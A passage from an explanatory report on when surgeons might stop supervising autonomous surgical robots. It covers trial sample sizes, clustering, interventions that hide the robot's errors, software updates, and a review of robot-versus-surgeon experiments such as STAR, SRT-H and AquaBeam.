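The number of cases alone didn't settle the matter, because doctors, rather than chance, had decided which patients got the robot. When Kalata and colleagues used regional differences in robot adoption to allow for this, the gap narrowed to 0.4% against 0.2%. Injury rates also depend on the surgeon's experience. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* found that 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten of these operations, and estimated that they would need 300 to 450 to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a more recent review, cites series of over 4,000 to 5,000 operations by experienced surgeons with major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%. An autonomous robot may not need practice, but the people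 who set it up do, so researchers should report each hospital's early operations separately as well as including them in the total.

### Patients in the same hospital

Patients at one hospital share staff, a camera and the staff's habits of setting up the robot, so their results tend to be alike. In a nationwide study, *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy*, hospitals that removed few gallbladders had more bile duct injuries. The fiftieth patient at a hospital therefore adds less information than the first patient at a new one, although the formula counts every patient as a separate piece of evidence.

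Statisticians measure this likeness with the intracluster correlation, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between hospitals. If each hospital uses only one of the two kinds of supervision, the researchers must multiply the number of patients by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation. With 50 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. The trial now needs about 23,300 patients per group instead of 15,600, spread over some 930 hospitals in all.

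Adding patients at the same hospitals helps little. With 500 patients per hospital, clustering reduces the effective sample size by a factor of 5.99, so 10,000 patients from 20 hospitals provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. The same 10,000 spread over 200 hospitals are equivalent to about 6,700. A manufacturer that reports many cases from a few enthusiastic hospitals therefore has much less evidence than it seems to.

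The correlation is hard to estimate. *Clustering in surgical trials* (Cook, Bruckner and colleagues, 2012) calculated it for ten trials. For surgical complications, the median was 0.005 between hospitals and 0.072 between surgeons, but most of the individual figures were very uncertain. At 0.072, the factor for groups of 50 would be 4.5. Those complications affected between 16% and 38% of patients, so the figures may not apply to an injury that affects 0.4%.

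Randomising patients within each hospital avoids most of the problem, because every hospital contributes to both groups and differences between hospitals largely cancel out. Cook and colleagues give a factor of 1 − ρ for this design, or 0.99 here, although that formula is for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. In practice, a surgeon who watches the robot closely in the morning may find it hard to leave it alone in the afternoon. If the surgeon keeps watching, the two groups will look more alike than they should.

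Clustering also weakens the evidence from an error-free run. As a rough guide, 750 error-free operations in groups of 50 count as about 500 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.4% to 0.6%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a more careful method for software, which doesn't assume independence and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the evidence.

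### What interventions hide

The early evidence has to come from supervised operations, because nobody would start by having an unsupervised robot operate on 15,600 patients. A surgeon who steps in protects the patient but also prevents researchers from seeing what the robot would have done next.

Suppose the surgeon intervened 20 times in 1,000 supervised operations, and two patients were seriously injured, both in operations without an intervention. If all 20 interventions were needless, the robot alone would have injured two patients, or 0.2%. If all 20 prevented a serious injury, it would have injured 22, or 2.2%. The robot's unsupervised rate could therefore be anywhere from half the 0.4% limit to more than five times that limit.

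A bigger trial would not narrow this range. With 100,000 operations, 2,000 interventions and 200 injuries, the range would still be 0.2% to 2.2%. In the smaller trial, chance widens the range further, because the 95% upper bound for 22 injuries in 1,000 operations is about 3.1%. If the two injuries in that trial had followed an intervention, the surgeon might have caused them, and the lower end of the range would be zero.

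The recorded injury rate of 0.2% is for the robot and the surgeon together, so a robot that makes more errors can look safe because the surgeon corrects more of them. Drug trials have a similar problem. The European Medicines Agency warns that a less effective drug can appear non-inferior if the patients taking it use more of another medicine that makes up for the difference.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a driverless car brakes doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. Checking this means reconstructing what would have happened without braking, from data recorded before the brakes came on, and the answer depends on the model used. Tissue is harder to model than traffic, so for surgery, expert judgment is probably the best substitute for such a model.

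Reviewers should work from a recording that stops just before the surgeon steps in, together with the movement the robot was planning. They shouldn't know how the patient did. The researchers should mix in recordings from operations without an intervention, stopped at similar moments, so that reviewers can't assume the surgeon stepped in every time. Two reviewers independently judge whether the robot was about to cause serious harm, and a third settles disagreements. Reviewers should be able to answer "unclear", because forcing a choice would make the results look more certain than they are.

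Suppose reviewers decide that 6 of the 20 interventions prevented serious harm, 11 did not and 3 are unclear. The robot's unsupervised rate is then between (2 + 6) / 1,000 = 0.8% and (2 + 6 + 3) / 1,000 = 1.1%. This range is far narrower than 0.2% to 2.2%, and the robot fails a limit of 0.4% because even the low end is above it.

The narrower range is reliable only if the reviewers judge accurately. Surgeons who watched whole operations predicted complications no better than chance, though it should be easier to see that a blade is heading for the wrong duct. The added recordings help test the reviewers, because the researchers know what the robot did next. If reviewers predict serious errors in many operations that went well, they are probably also too harsh on the robot when they judge the interventions. Testing whether they are too lenient requires recordings of serious errors that nobody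 stopped, which can be made safely only on a model or on tissue outside the body.

Reviewers also can't tell how the rest of an operation would have gone if the surgeon hadn't taken over. Even if the takeover was unnecessary, the robot might have made a different error five minutes later.

None of this is possible if the hospital records only that the surgeon intervened. Salako and Muhammad found that when a record of failures doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious analysis can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For each intervention, the hospital should keep the video, the robot's plan, the time and the surgeon's reason for intervening.

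### Ways to manage with fewer patients

Researchers can reduce the number of patients by using other evidence, but each kind requires an assumption that could be wrong.

| Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Near misses | They lead to injury equally often in both groups |
| Simulation | The simulated patients go wrong in the ways that real ones do |
| Bench and animal tests | Performance on the model predicts harm in patients |
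| Bayesian pooling | The earlier cases are relevant to this robot and these patients |

Counting near misses reduces the number of patients needed the most. If there are ten near misses for every injury, a 0.4% injury rate corresponds to a 4% near-miss rate. If the margin is also raised tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 percentage points, the trial needs about 1,500 patients per group instead of 15,600. But the ratio of near misses to injuries could easily change when the surgeon leaves. A surgeon at the table may stop a slipping clip from causing a leak, and the same slip could be far more dangerous with nobody watching. Researchers should therefore check the ratio separately for each kind of near miss and keep counting injuries.

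Simulation can provide a very large number of cases. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The paper accepts simulated evidence only to the extent that the simulation can be trusted. Simulators are good for finding faults, and even one simulated cut through the wrong duct is a reason to stop and investigate. A million simulated operations without an error tell us much less about how the robot will perform on patients, because the programmers may have left out the conditions that would cause the robot to make mistakes.

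Bench and animal tests involve real physics but not a human patient. For *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 22 experts about testing robots that remove clots from the brain. The panel wanted technical measures, such as success rate and the force on vessel walls, for simulations, bench models and human cadavers, and clinical outcomes for living animals. Cadavers have more accurate anatomy than pigs, but pigs can be tested alive. The position statement treats finding out how bench measurements relate to complications in patients as an early priority. There is no agreed figure for how much force is too much, partly because there is no meaningful way to measure the force in patients. Bench tests therefore can't yet show whether a robot that presses more gently on a plastic artery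 will tear fewer arteries in patients.

Bayesian pooling is a formal way to give credit for earlier evidence. The assessor begins with a range of plausible error rates, weighted by how likely each one seems, and updates the weights as new cases arrive. Suppose the robot has done 750 error-free operations in another country, and the assessor counts each as half a local case. The robot would then need 375 new error-free operations, rather than 750, to bring the upper bound on its error rate down to 0.4%. A larger fraction would reduce the number of new cases needed, so a manufacturer would no doubt prefer one.

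A prior, or starting assumption about the error rate, can affect the result even when it is meant to be neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for basing the prior on real information, because supposedly neutral priors can conflict when the data contain no errors. For example, after 750 operations without an error, two common priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give upper bounds on the error rate of 0.40% and 0.26%. An assessor should show the result for several priors, including a pessimistic one. If the robot passes only with the optimistic priors, it needs more cases.

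### Unusual anatomy

A good overall record may contain almost no information about the patients who most need a surgeon. Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual arrangement of ducts. A run of 750 error-free operations would include about 15 of them. The upper bound on the rate of serious errors would then be about 0.4% for all patients, but 18% for those with unusual ducts.

Difficult cases go wrong more often. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* divided patients into three groups by risk. In ordinary keyhole surgery, the rate of bile duct injury rose from 0.15% in the low-risk group to 0.33% in the high-risk group. With a surgeon-steered robot, it rose from 0.47% to 1.03%. An autonomous robot might do much worse on anatomy it has rarely encountered, because a puzzled surgeon can slow down or ask a colleague.

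Waiting for unusual cases would take too long, because a hospital would have to operate on about 37,500 patients to get 750 with these ducts. Researchers can instead recruit such patients at specialist centres and report their results separately. They then weight each group's results by its share of ordinary patients to calculate an overall rate. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for automated driving, also keeps a separate failure probability for each situation, so that good results in easy driving don't obscure poor results in difficult conditions.

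If too few patients have a rare anatomy to test the robot on it, the robot's operating conditions should exclude that anatomy, and the researchers have to test how reliably staff recognise it before the robot starts. If 2% of patients had such an anatomy and staff missed one in five of them, the robot would still operate on 0.4% of all patients without having been properly tested on ducts like theirs.

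### After a software update

An error-free run counts only for the version of the software that produced it, so strictly speaking, the count of cases restarts at zero when the software changes. If the manufacturer retrains the part that recognises ducts, for example, the new version may do better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made.

Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, because most updates change little. Researchers in software reliability have studied how to keep part of it. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) covers a new system that its developers think is better than the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to claims such as "proven in use". How much of the old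 record can be counted depends on how strongly the assessor can justify believing that the new version is at least as good.

For example, suppose the old version had a serious error rate of 0.2% and engineers see a 5% chance that the update introduced a fault that adds 2 percentage points. The expected error rate is now:

95% × 0.2% + 5% × 2.2% = 0.30%

A 5% chance of a bad fault has raised the expected error rate by half. About 82 error-free operations would reduce that chance to 1%. But if the possible fault adds only 0.2 points to the error rate, doubling it, the same reduction would take about 820 operations. The old record is therefore most useful when engineers have good reason to think that any new fault would be large and obvious.

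Before the new version operates on a patient, engineers can test it on recordings of past operations and examine every point where it would have acted differently. They can also use shadow deployment, in which the new software receives live images and records what it would do while a surgeon or the old version operates. As with interventions, neither method shows what would have happened after the first different movement, because the tissue responded to the movement that was actually made.

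Regulators haven't settled how much new testing an update should require. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering shadow deployment and review by clinicians, and has asked for advice on sample sizes. Manufacturers might also agree with regulators in advance which changes they can make and how they will test them. This works best for discrete updates, but generative AI may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any deliberate change. Monitoring after release could detect some of this.

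Frequent updates could prevent a robot from ever building up an adequate record. If hospitals use it for 200 operations a month and the manufacturer retrains it every month, no version will have more than 200 cases, and even a month without failures gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. To reach 750 cases on one version, the manufacturer would have to leave the software unchanged for nearly four months.

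## What comparisons of robots with surgeons have found

The published comparisons of robots with surgeons are far smaller than the thousands of patients those calculations call for. The largest consists of repeated runs of a training exercise. Most of the experiments with newer robots involve fewer than a dozen operations, often with one surgeon for comparison and sometimes with none. These studies can show that a robot can do a task and how its work differs from a person's. But none compared the same robot with and without a supervisor, so a hospital that wants to know whether its surgeons can stop supervising has to look at less prominent details, especially how often somebody helped the robot.

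### Bowel suturing and peg transfer

After removing a diseased piece of bowel, a surgeon sews the two ends together with a ring of stitches. If the stitches are too far apart, the contents of the bowel can leak into the abdomen, which can kill the patient. A machine ought to be good at spacing stitches evenly, and researchers in the United States built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to do it. People first put fluorescent markers on the tissue so that a special camera could track it. STAR then followed a plan from hand-written software, unlike the newer robots that learn from examples.

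Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised Autonomous Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, compared STAR with expert surgeons who used either keyhole instruments or a surgeon-steered robot. They tested STAR on pig bowel outside the body and, through an open incision, in living pigs. They measured the spacing of the stitches, the pressure at which the join leaked, how often the needle had to be removed after a mistake, how much the join narrowed the bowel, and the time taken. They judged STAR's results better overall. Leak pressure is the most interesting measure because it tests whether the join keeps the bowel's contents in.

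In about 40% of the trials, presumably the harder ones, the researchers stepped in to guide or adjust STAR. The result is therefore good evidence of how STAR performs with an attentive engineer beside it.

In 2022, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved STAR to keyhole surgery, where the camera shows less and the instruments have less room. This time the software produced several plans and a person chose one. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, reports that in four living pigs the robot's needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch depth were more consistent than expert surgeons'. The team followed the pigs for a week, but four animals are far too few to compare leak rates. Choosing the plan was also still a form of step approval, so the experiment could not show how STAR would perform if nobody checked its plans.

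A comparison on peg transfer included many more trials. In *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (2022), Hwang, Ichnowski and colleagues automated the exercise on a research version of the da Vinci, with a depth camera overhead. The study covered 3,384 transfers by the robot, a surgical resident (a doctor training as a surgeon) and nine volunteers, who steered the same kind of robot. The automated robot was about as accurate as the resident, and faster and more consistent than any of the people.

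The peg experiment is about as well controlled as any comparison so far, because the robot and the people used the same equipment on the same board. Only one of the people, a resident, had surgical training, although the result is sometimes described as a robot beating surgeons. The pegs are rigid, visible and always in the same arrangement, so the experiment mainly tests calibration and control.

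### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment so far to the cystic duct task, carried out on pig gallbladders. The system controls a da Vinci by itself through the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal, which the paper divides into 17 steps. These include grabbing the gallbladder, placing each clip and cutting the two tubes that connect it to the body (the cystic duct and an artery).

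The software has two layers. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains how they divide the work. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes the five latest camera images and produces three outputs:

- the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a flag for whether the robot needs to correct something
- a correction in words, such as an instruction to move the right arm to the right

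The lower layer receives the step if the flag is off, or the correction if it is on. It combines that instruction with images from the main camera and two small cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of movement, and then the cycle repeats.

Both layers learned by imitating people, who steered the robot through the steps on more than 30 pig gallbladders while a computer recorded the images and movements. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), this produced about 18,000 short demonstrations. In some of them, the person deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. Without such demonstrations, a robot that learns from skilled people has few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because skilled people seldom make one.

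Kim and colleagues then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed all 17 steps on every one. When the robot paused, people loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter, as a nurse normally would. Nobody corrected the robot's movements or took over. The SRT-H results are therefore more informative about supervision than STAR's, although eight successes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost a third.

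The robot made mistakes and corrected them itself. In one video on the project page, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the upper layer redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots the target or fails to grasp the gallbladder, then tries again. The upper layer chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction from 18 possible movements only 70% of the time. The robot could still finish every case because a wrong instruction lasts only three seconds before the next one replaces it.

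Self-correction works well for a gripper moving through empty space but much less well for a blade, because a robot can't undo a cut. The project page limits the aim to recovering from "small, non-critical mistakes". A hospital would therefore want to know how many self-corrections came just before a serious error, and to count those as near misses.

The team compared SRT-H with only one expert surgeon, who did the same task. SRT-H moved its instruments less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. The team altered the instruments so that they went through the motions without clipping or cutting anything, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same gallbladders. This was a sensible way to give both equally difficult anatomy, but the comparison couldn't measure whether the clips held or the cuts were in the right place, the results that matter most to a patient, so it doesn't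 show that SRT-H is safer than the surgeon.

The gallbladders also lay outside the body. They didn't bleed or move with each breath, no neighbouring organs got in the way, and without a patient the test couldn't show whether a leak would develop days later. The researchers tried one variation, with red dye in place of blood, and SRT-H still performed well although its training had included nothing like it. The dye changed the colour of the scene, but SRT-H has not had to deal with real bleeding, which also fills the view and continues until somebody stops it.

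Further tests of the same approach have been small. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), researchers ran a single-camera version of SRT-H on the real robot and in a simulator that generates video of what would happen. Over three gallbladder tasks with three trials each, the success rate in the simulator nearly matched the rate on the robot. That is encouraging, but nine trials are too few to rely on. Other teams can train systems on *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset with over 18,000 demonstrations of the same phase of surgery. The strongest evidence for SRT-H still comes from the people who built it, so independent results would be welcome.

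### Kidneys, knees and blood vessels on the bench

In 2026 researchers had robots perform harder tasks autonomously, mostly on models. The most informative of these experiments concerns kidney cancer. A surgeon who removes part of a kidney tries to cut out the tumour with a thin layer of healthy tissue around it. A layer that is too thin may leave cancer behind, while one that is too thick removes more healthy kidney than necessary.

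Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, built a two-armed robot to remove kidney tumours. One arm gently pulls the tumour away with a suction cup while the other cuts with an electric tool. The surrounding tissue soon hides the tumour, and everything changes shape as the robot cuts. The robot therefore stops before each cut, photographs the surface with a depth camera, and uses software trained in a simulator to estimate where the tumour now lies. It then plans the next cut, which a human supervisor must approve before the cutting arm moves.

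The team made gel kidneys from scans of four patients. The robot operated on two copies of each kidney, and a qualified urologist operated on one copy of each.

| Result | Robot (8 operations) | Surgeon (4 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours removed with a clear edge | 8 | 4 |
| Average layer of healthy tissue | 6.4 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Thinnest point, on average | 2.2 mm | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
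| Average time | 12 min 2 s | 3 min 46 s |

The robot cut more evenly than the surgeon and stayed further from the tumour at the closest point, but it took more than three times as long and removed over twice as much tissue. Much of that reflects different aims. The researchers set the robot to leave a 6-millimetre margin, while the surgeon worked as they would on a real patient, using scissors and a hand-held electric pen. Kilmer and colleagues say the results don't show that the robot is as good as or better than a surgeon.

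Eight clear edges in a row would be common for surgeons too. In clinical practice, about 5.5% of these operations leave cancer at the edge, according to a figure that Kilmer and colleagues quote. At that rate, a surgeon would have a 64% chance of getting clear edges in all eight operations. The robot's 77 cuts add little statistical evidence, because each cut changes the shape of the tissue for the next one.

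The log of human help is more informative than the success rate. The supervisor rejected the robot's plan 20 times and asked for a new one each time, usually because stray points in the camera image had distorted the estimate of the tumour's position. Eight of those requests came in one operation. The suction cup also lost its grip on one patient's small tumour three times, and somebody reattached it by hand. Only two of the eight operations needed neither kind of help.

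Without help, at least one of the eight operations would have stopped unfinished, because the robot had no way of regaining its grip. At worst, all six operations in which somebody helped would have failed. The unsupervised failure rate in this experiment would therefore have been between one in eight and six in eight, although the recorded rate was zero. Kilmer and colleagues hope to have the software detect its own uncertainty and request a new plan, which would remove some of the need for help if it worked.

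A cut into the tumour is also difficult for a supervisor to catch. The surface may look normal, and nobody finds out until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. Because watching the cutting would do little to prevent this error and checking the plan might do a lot, a surgeon might be able to stop watching continuously in this operation long before they stop approving each cut.

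Lu and colleagues report an 86% success rate for the knee-cutting robot ArthroCut, but that is an average over six cuts, and a patient needs all six. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven trials, while the cut across the shinbone and one of the angled cuts on the thighbone succeeded only four times each. Between one and four of the seven knees therefore had six good cuts, depending on how many of the failures occurred in the same knees. When the team fitted the implant, a small gap was visible under the part that sits on the shinbone. They compared ArthroCut with other AI systems, which it beat easily, but not with a surgeon. Given the failed cuts and the lack of a comparison with a surgeon, it seems too early to discuss withdrawing supervision.

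Stroke robots are further from the clinic than ARPA-H's ambitions might suggest. In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained software to steer a guidewire and catheter (a thin tube) up from the body's main artery towards the brain. They did not attempt to remove a clot. The software learned entirely in simulation, by trial and error, and then controlled real instruments in a transparent printed model of one patient's arteries. The team tested two versions, one trained on that patient's anatomy and one on ten patients' anatomy.

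| Destination | Success in simulation | Success in the printed model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower neck artery, right | 100% for both versions | 10/10 for both |
| Artery to the brain, right | 100% for both | 7/10 and 8/10 |
| Lower neck artery, left | 100% for both | 0/10 for both |
| Artery to the brain, left | 94% and 76% | 0/10 for both |

The fall from 100% to zero on the left is a strong reason not to treat simulated cases as equivalent to real ones. The model and the patient's anatomy were the same in both, so an unfamiliar patient can't explain the failure. The researchers suspect that friction and the stiffness of the instruments differed from the simulation.

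For comparison, a specialist with ten years' experience as a consultant succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts on the right and 2 out of 10 on the left. The left side is harder because the artery branches off at a sharp angle and the catheter in this test was straight. In a hospital, the specialist would have switched to a curved one. Robertshaw and colleagues call the left-sided task "superhuman" for this reason, and the result there reveals little about how the robot compares with normal practice. The right side is the fairer test, and the specialist did at least as well as the robot on it. A robot with this record would be no use in a town without a specialist, because nobody could take over when it failed. Robertshaw and colleagues see shared control, with a clinician making the decisions, as the realistic next step.

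*EndoRSI* (2026) handles repeated attempts better than most experiments this small. Its robot guided the tip of an endoscope, a flexible camera, through windpipes from dead pigs, and one experienced and one novice operator did the same by remote control. The second round had 147 attempts but only three windpipes, so the researchers treated the windpipes, not the attempts, as the independent cases. They also alternated between the robot and the people so that wear on the tissue would not favour either. Even so, the study tested only one experienced operator, who can't represent experienced operators in general.

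### Robots in living animals

Living tissue bleeds and moves, so the natural next step is to test robots on animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a robot on appendix removal in living rabbits. They clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. Two general-purpose robot arms, holding a grasper and an electric cutting instrument, then attempted the operation on four other rabbits.

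The robot completed the appendix removal in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it moved the instruments from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching them. In the fourth rabbit, a safety mechanism stopped the arm at the handover, before the learned software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the controller and not to the software, but the operation still needed a surgeon. All four rabbits survived a week with no visible problems.

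In the three successful cases, the surgeon helped by placing the instruments at the start and pressing a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. There are four phases: approach the appendix, lift it, approach with the cutter, and cut. The team had intended the software to identify the phase from the video, but with the camera used on the living rabbits, its estimate matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, no better than picking a phase at random. In earlier simulations, the robot's success rate fell from 81% to 25% when it used the software's estimate instead of the true phase.

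The surgeon never had to correct the robot's movements in those three rabbits, so a log of interventions would be empty, even though the surgeon decided when the robot should start to cut. A complete record of human help has to include what people tell the robot as well as how often they stop it.

This result is still impressive because the robot learned to operate on living tissue from a little over two hours of recordings. But it operated autonomously for just over a minute in total, on three animals in one day, with no surgeon's results for comparison. Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy. They also describe earlier work by Long and colleagues, whose robot learned in simulation and then did three supporting tasks in a living animal: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips.

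Some robots take over the assistant's job instead of the surgeon's. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* compares an automatic assistant with human assistants at three levels of experience in a simulated gallbladder removal. The same surgeon operated each time, so differences between surgeons could not affect the results. A trial of supervision could likewise use the same robot throughout.

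Liang and colleagues reported in July 2026 that a senior surgeon had also used humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two living pigs. The surgeon steered the instruments from a console throughout both operations, although the pictures made it look as if the robots were operating alone. People placed the clips with ordinary keyhole instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second, and staff had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first and four times in the second. The second pig had a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. These results help show whether a cheap, human-shaped robot can hold surgical tools steadily, but not whether a surgeon can stop supervising one.

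### Robots that already do a step in patients

Evidence from patients comes from older robots that did narrower tasks. For bone milling, the trial of the hip robot ROBODOC is still the most relevant, mainly because surgeons had to finish 13 of the robot's 74 operations by hand.

The best comparison is a trial of AquaBeam, a robot that removes excess prostate tissue with a jet of water. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes it as the first robot the FDA cleared to remove tissue autonomously. The surgeon marks the area to remove on an ultrasound image, and the robot removes it while the surgeon watches the ultrasound and can stop the jet. In the trial, called WATER and published in 2018, Gilling and colleagues randomly assigned 181 men to AquaBeam or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electric loop. Neither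 the patients nor the people assessing them knew which operation each man had received.

After six months, symptoms had improved by 16.9 points on a 35-point scale with AquaBeam and by 15.1 with the standard operation, enough to show that AquaBeam was non-inferior. Within three months, 26% of the AquaBeam group and 42% of the other group had a complication that counted towards the trial's main safety measure. The robot spent about 4 minutes removing tissue, compared with 27 for the surgeons.

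This trial is a proper clinical comparison on outcomes that patients care about, and the robot did well. A hospital could reasonably use it to decide that the robot should do this step. But a surgeon drew the plan and supervised the cutting in every AquaBeam operation, so the trial can't show how many of the good results depended on the surgeon. Ending supervision would save only four minutes of watching per patient, so few hospitals would think it worth running a second trial to find out.

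Errors are much easier to measure in hair harvesting, because the ARTAS iX robot takes hundreds of follicles from one scalp and researchers can count how many it damages. Even a few patients provide a large sample of follicles. But follicles on the same scalp are alike, so the result may not hold for a patient with different hair.

Robots have also worked autonomously on more delicate parts of the body. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* mentions a first study in humans of a robot that opened a path to the inner ear by itself, so that surgeons could fit a cochlear implant, a device that restores some hearing. A first human study normally tests whether a procedure is feasible and reasonably safe. It would take a later trial of a different kind to find out whether patients do as well without a surgeon watching.

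### The main comparisons side by side

In the last column, "against" means that the study gives a positive reason to keep the surgeon involved.

| Study | Human comparator | Robot's cases | Help given | Bearing on stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016: bowel stitching | Expert surgeons | Pig bowel outside the body and living pigs | Guidance or adjustment in about 40% of trials | Against, because the robot often needed help |
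| STAR, 2022: keyhole bowel stitching | Expert surgeons | Included four living pigs | A person chose the plan | Little; nobody tested it without plan approval |
| Automated peg transfer | One surgical resident and nine volunteers | Part of a total of 3,384 transfers | Calibration beforehand | None; no anatomy to misjudge |
| SRT-H: gallbladder clipping and cutting | One expert surgeon, for movement and time only | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Clip loading and tool changes | Some, but not for living patients |
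| Kidney tumour removal | One urologist, four operations | Eight gel kidneys | Approval of every plan, 20 new plans, three manual fixes | Against, because six of eight needed help |
| ArthroCut: knee bone cutting | None | Seven model knees | Planned cuts supplied in advance | Against, because at least three knees had a failed cut |
| Stroke catheter steering | One neuroradiologist | Ten attempts per task and version, in one artery model | Destination supplied in advance | Against, because every left-sided attempt failed |
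| Rabbit appendix removal | None | Four living rabbits | Surgeon set each phase and finished one case by hand | Against, because the robot couldn't judge the phase |
| Humanoid gallbladder removal | None | Two living pigs | Surgeon steered throughout | None |
| ROBODOC: hip bone milling | Conventional surgery in 80 patients | 74 patients | Surgeons finished 13 operations | Against, because the robot often stopped early |
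| AquaBeam: prostate tissue removal | Standard surgery in 65 men | 116 men | Surgeon set the plan and watched | Little; it supports using the robot under supervision |

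## How well surgeons catch a robot's errors and whether it can call for help

So far the surgeon's catch rate has been assumed, usually at 50%. Nobody seems to have measured it for surgeons watching an autonomous robot. Colan and colleagues reviewed research on robotic assistants and rejected 41 of the 96 articles they read in full for including nothing about the people working with the robot. The studies they kept mostly measured workload, speed and confidence. Any estimate of the catch rate must therefore rely on related evidence, much of it about people who supervise other machines.

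### The steps of a rescue

To rescue a patient from a robot's error, the surgeon has to notice the error, understand it, decide what to do, take control and repair the damage. If the surgeon independently has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of these five steps, the chance of rescuing the patient is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The surgeon also has to finish in time. Suppose that a clip slides off the cystic duct 15 seconds before the robot is due to cut. In another operation, the robot cuts an artery by mistake. The times below are invented, for a surgeon who is watching:

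| Step | Slipped clip | Cut artery |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 4 seconds | 1 second |
| Understand it | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Decide what to do | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Take control | 1 second, to press stop | 10 seconds, to take over the instruments |
| Total before the repair starts | 10 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Repair | Put on a new clip | Find the artery and close it |

The surgeon stops the robot five seconds before it cuts the unclipped duct, and the patient is unharmed. A surgeon two minutes away would arrive too late, unless the robot detected the missing clip and stopped by itself.

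If the robot cuts the artery, the surgeon can only limit the harm, because the cut is over before anyone can react. If the artery bleeds at 200 millilitres a minute, the patient loses 60 millilitres before a watching surgeon starts the repair, or 460 if the surgeon is two minutes away. Most adults can tolerate losing 460 millilitres, which is about what a blood donor gives. But the blood also hides the artery from the camera, so the repair is harder for a surgeon who arrives later.

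### Attention, trust and awareness

Watching a machine that seldom goes wrong is tedious, and people get worse at it. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task. It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of declining vigilance, only four of them done during real work. In one of the four, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of looking for submarines or 45 minutes of looking for aircraft, but in another, 16 radar operators showed no decline.

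Clipping and cutting the cystic duct takes only minutes, so a surgeon who watches one operation may not have time to lose concentration. A surgeon who supervises the same step all day, or who watches a robot operate for two hours, is more like the radar operators.

Trust is probably a bigger problem than tiredness. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when researchers made it less reliable, but still caught fewer than people who did the task by hand. Other studies the paper cites found complacency in experts as well as novices, so choosing senior surgeons as supervisors would not necessarily prevent it. In aviation, an extreme case, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of any failure, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop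 Performance Problem*.

Familiarity can also make people slower to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a mobile robot that was programmed to fail at a set point and decided when to take over. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall. People who knew the robot better gave it more time to recover. The gallbladder robot SRT-H often recovers from a missed grasp, so a surgeon who watched it every week would soon learn to wait. That habit is dangerous when the robot is holding a blade, though it is sensible with a gripper.

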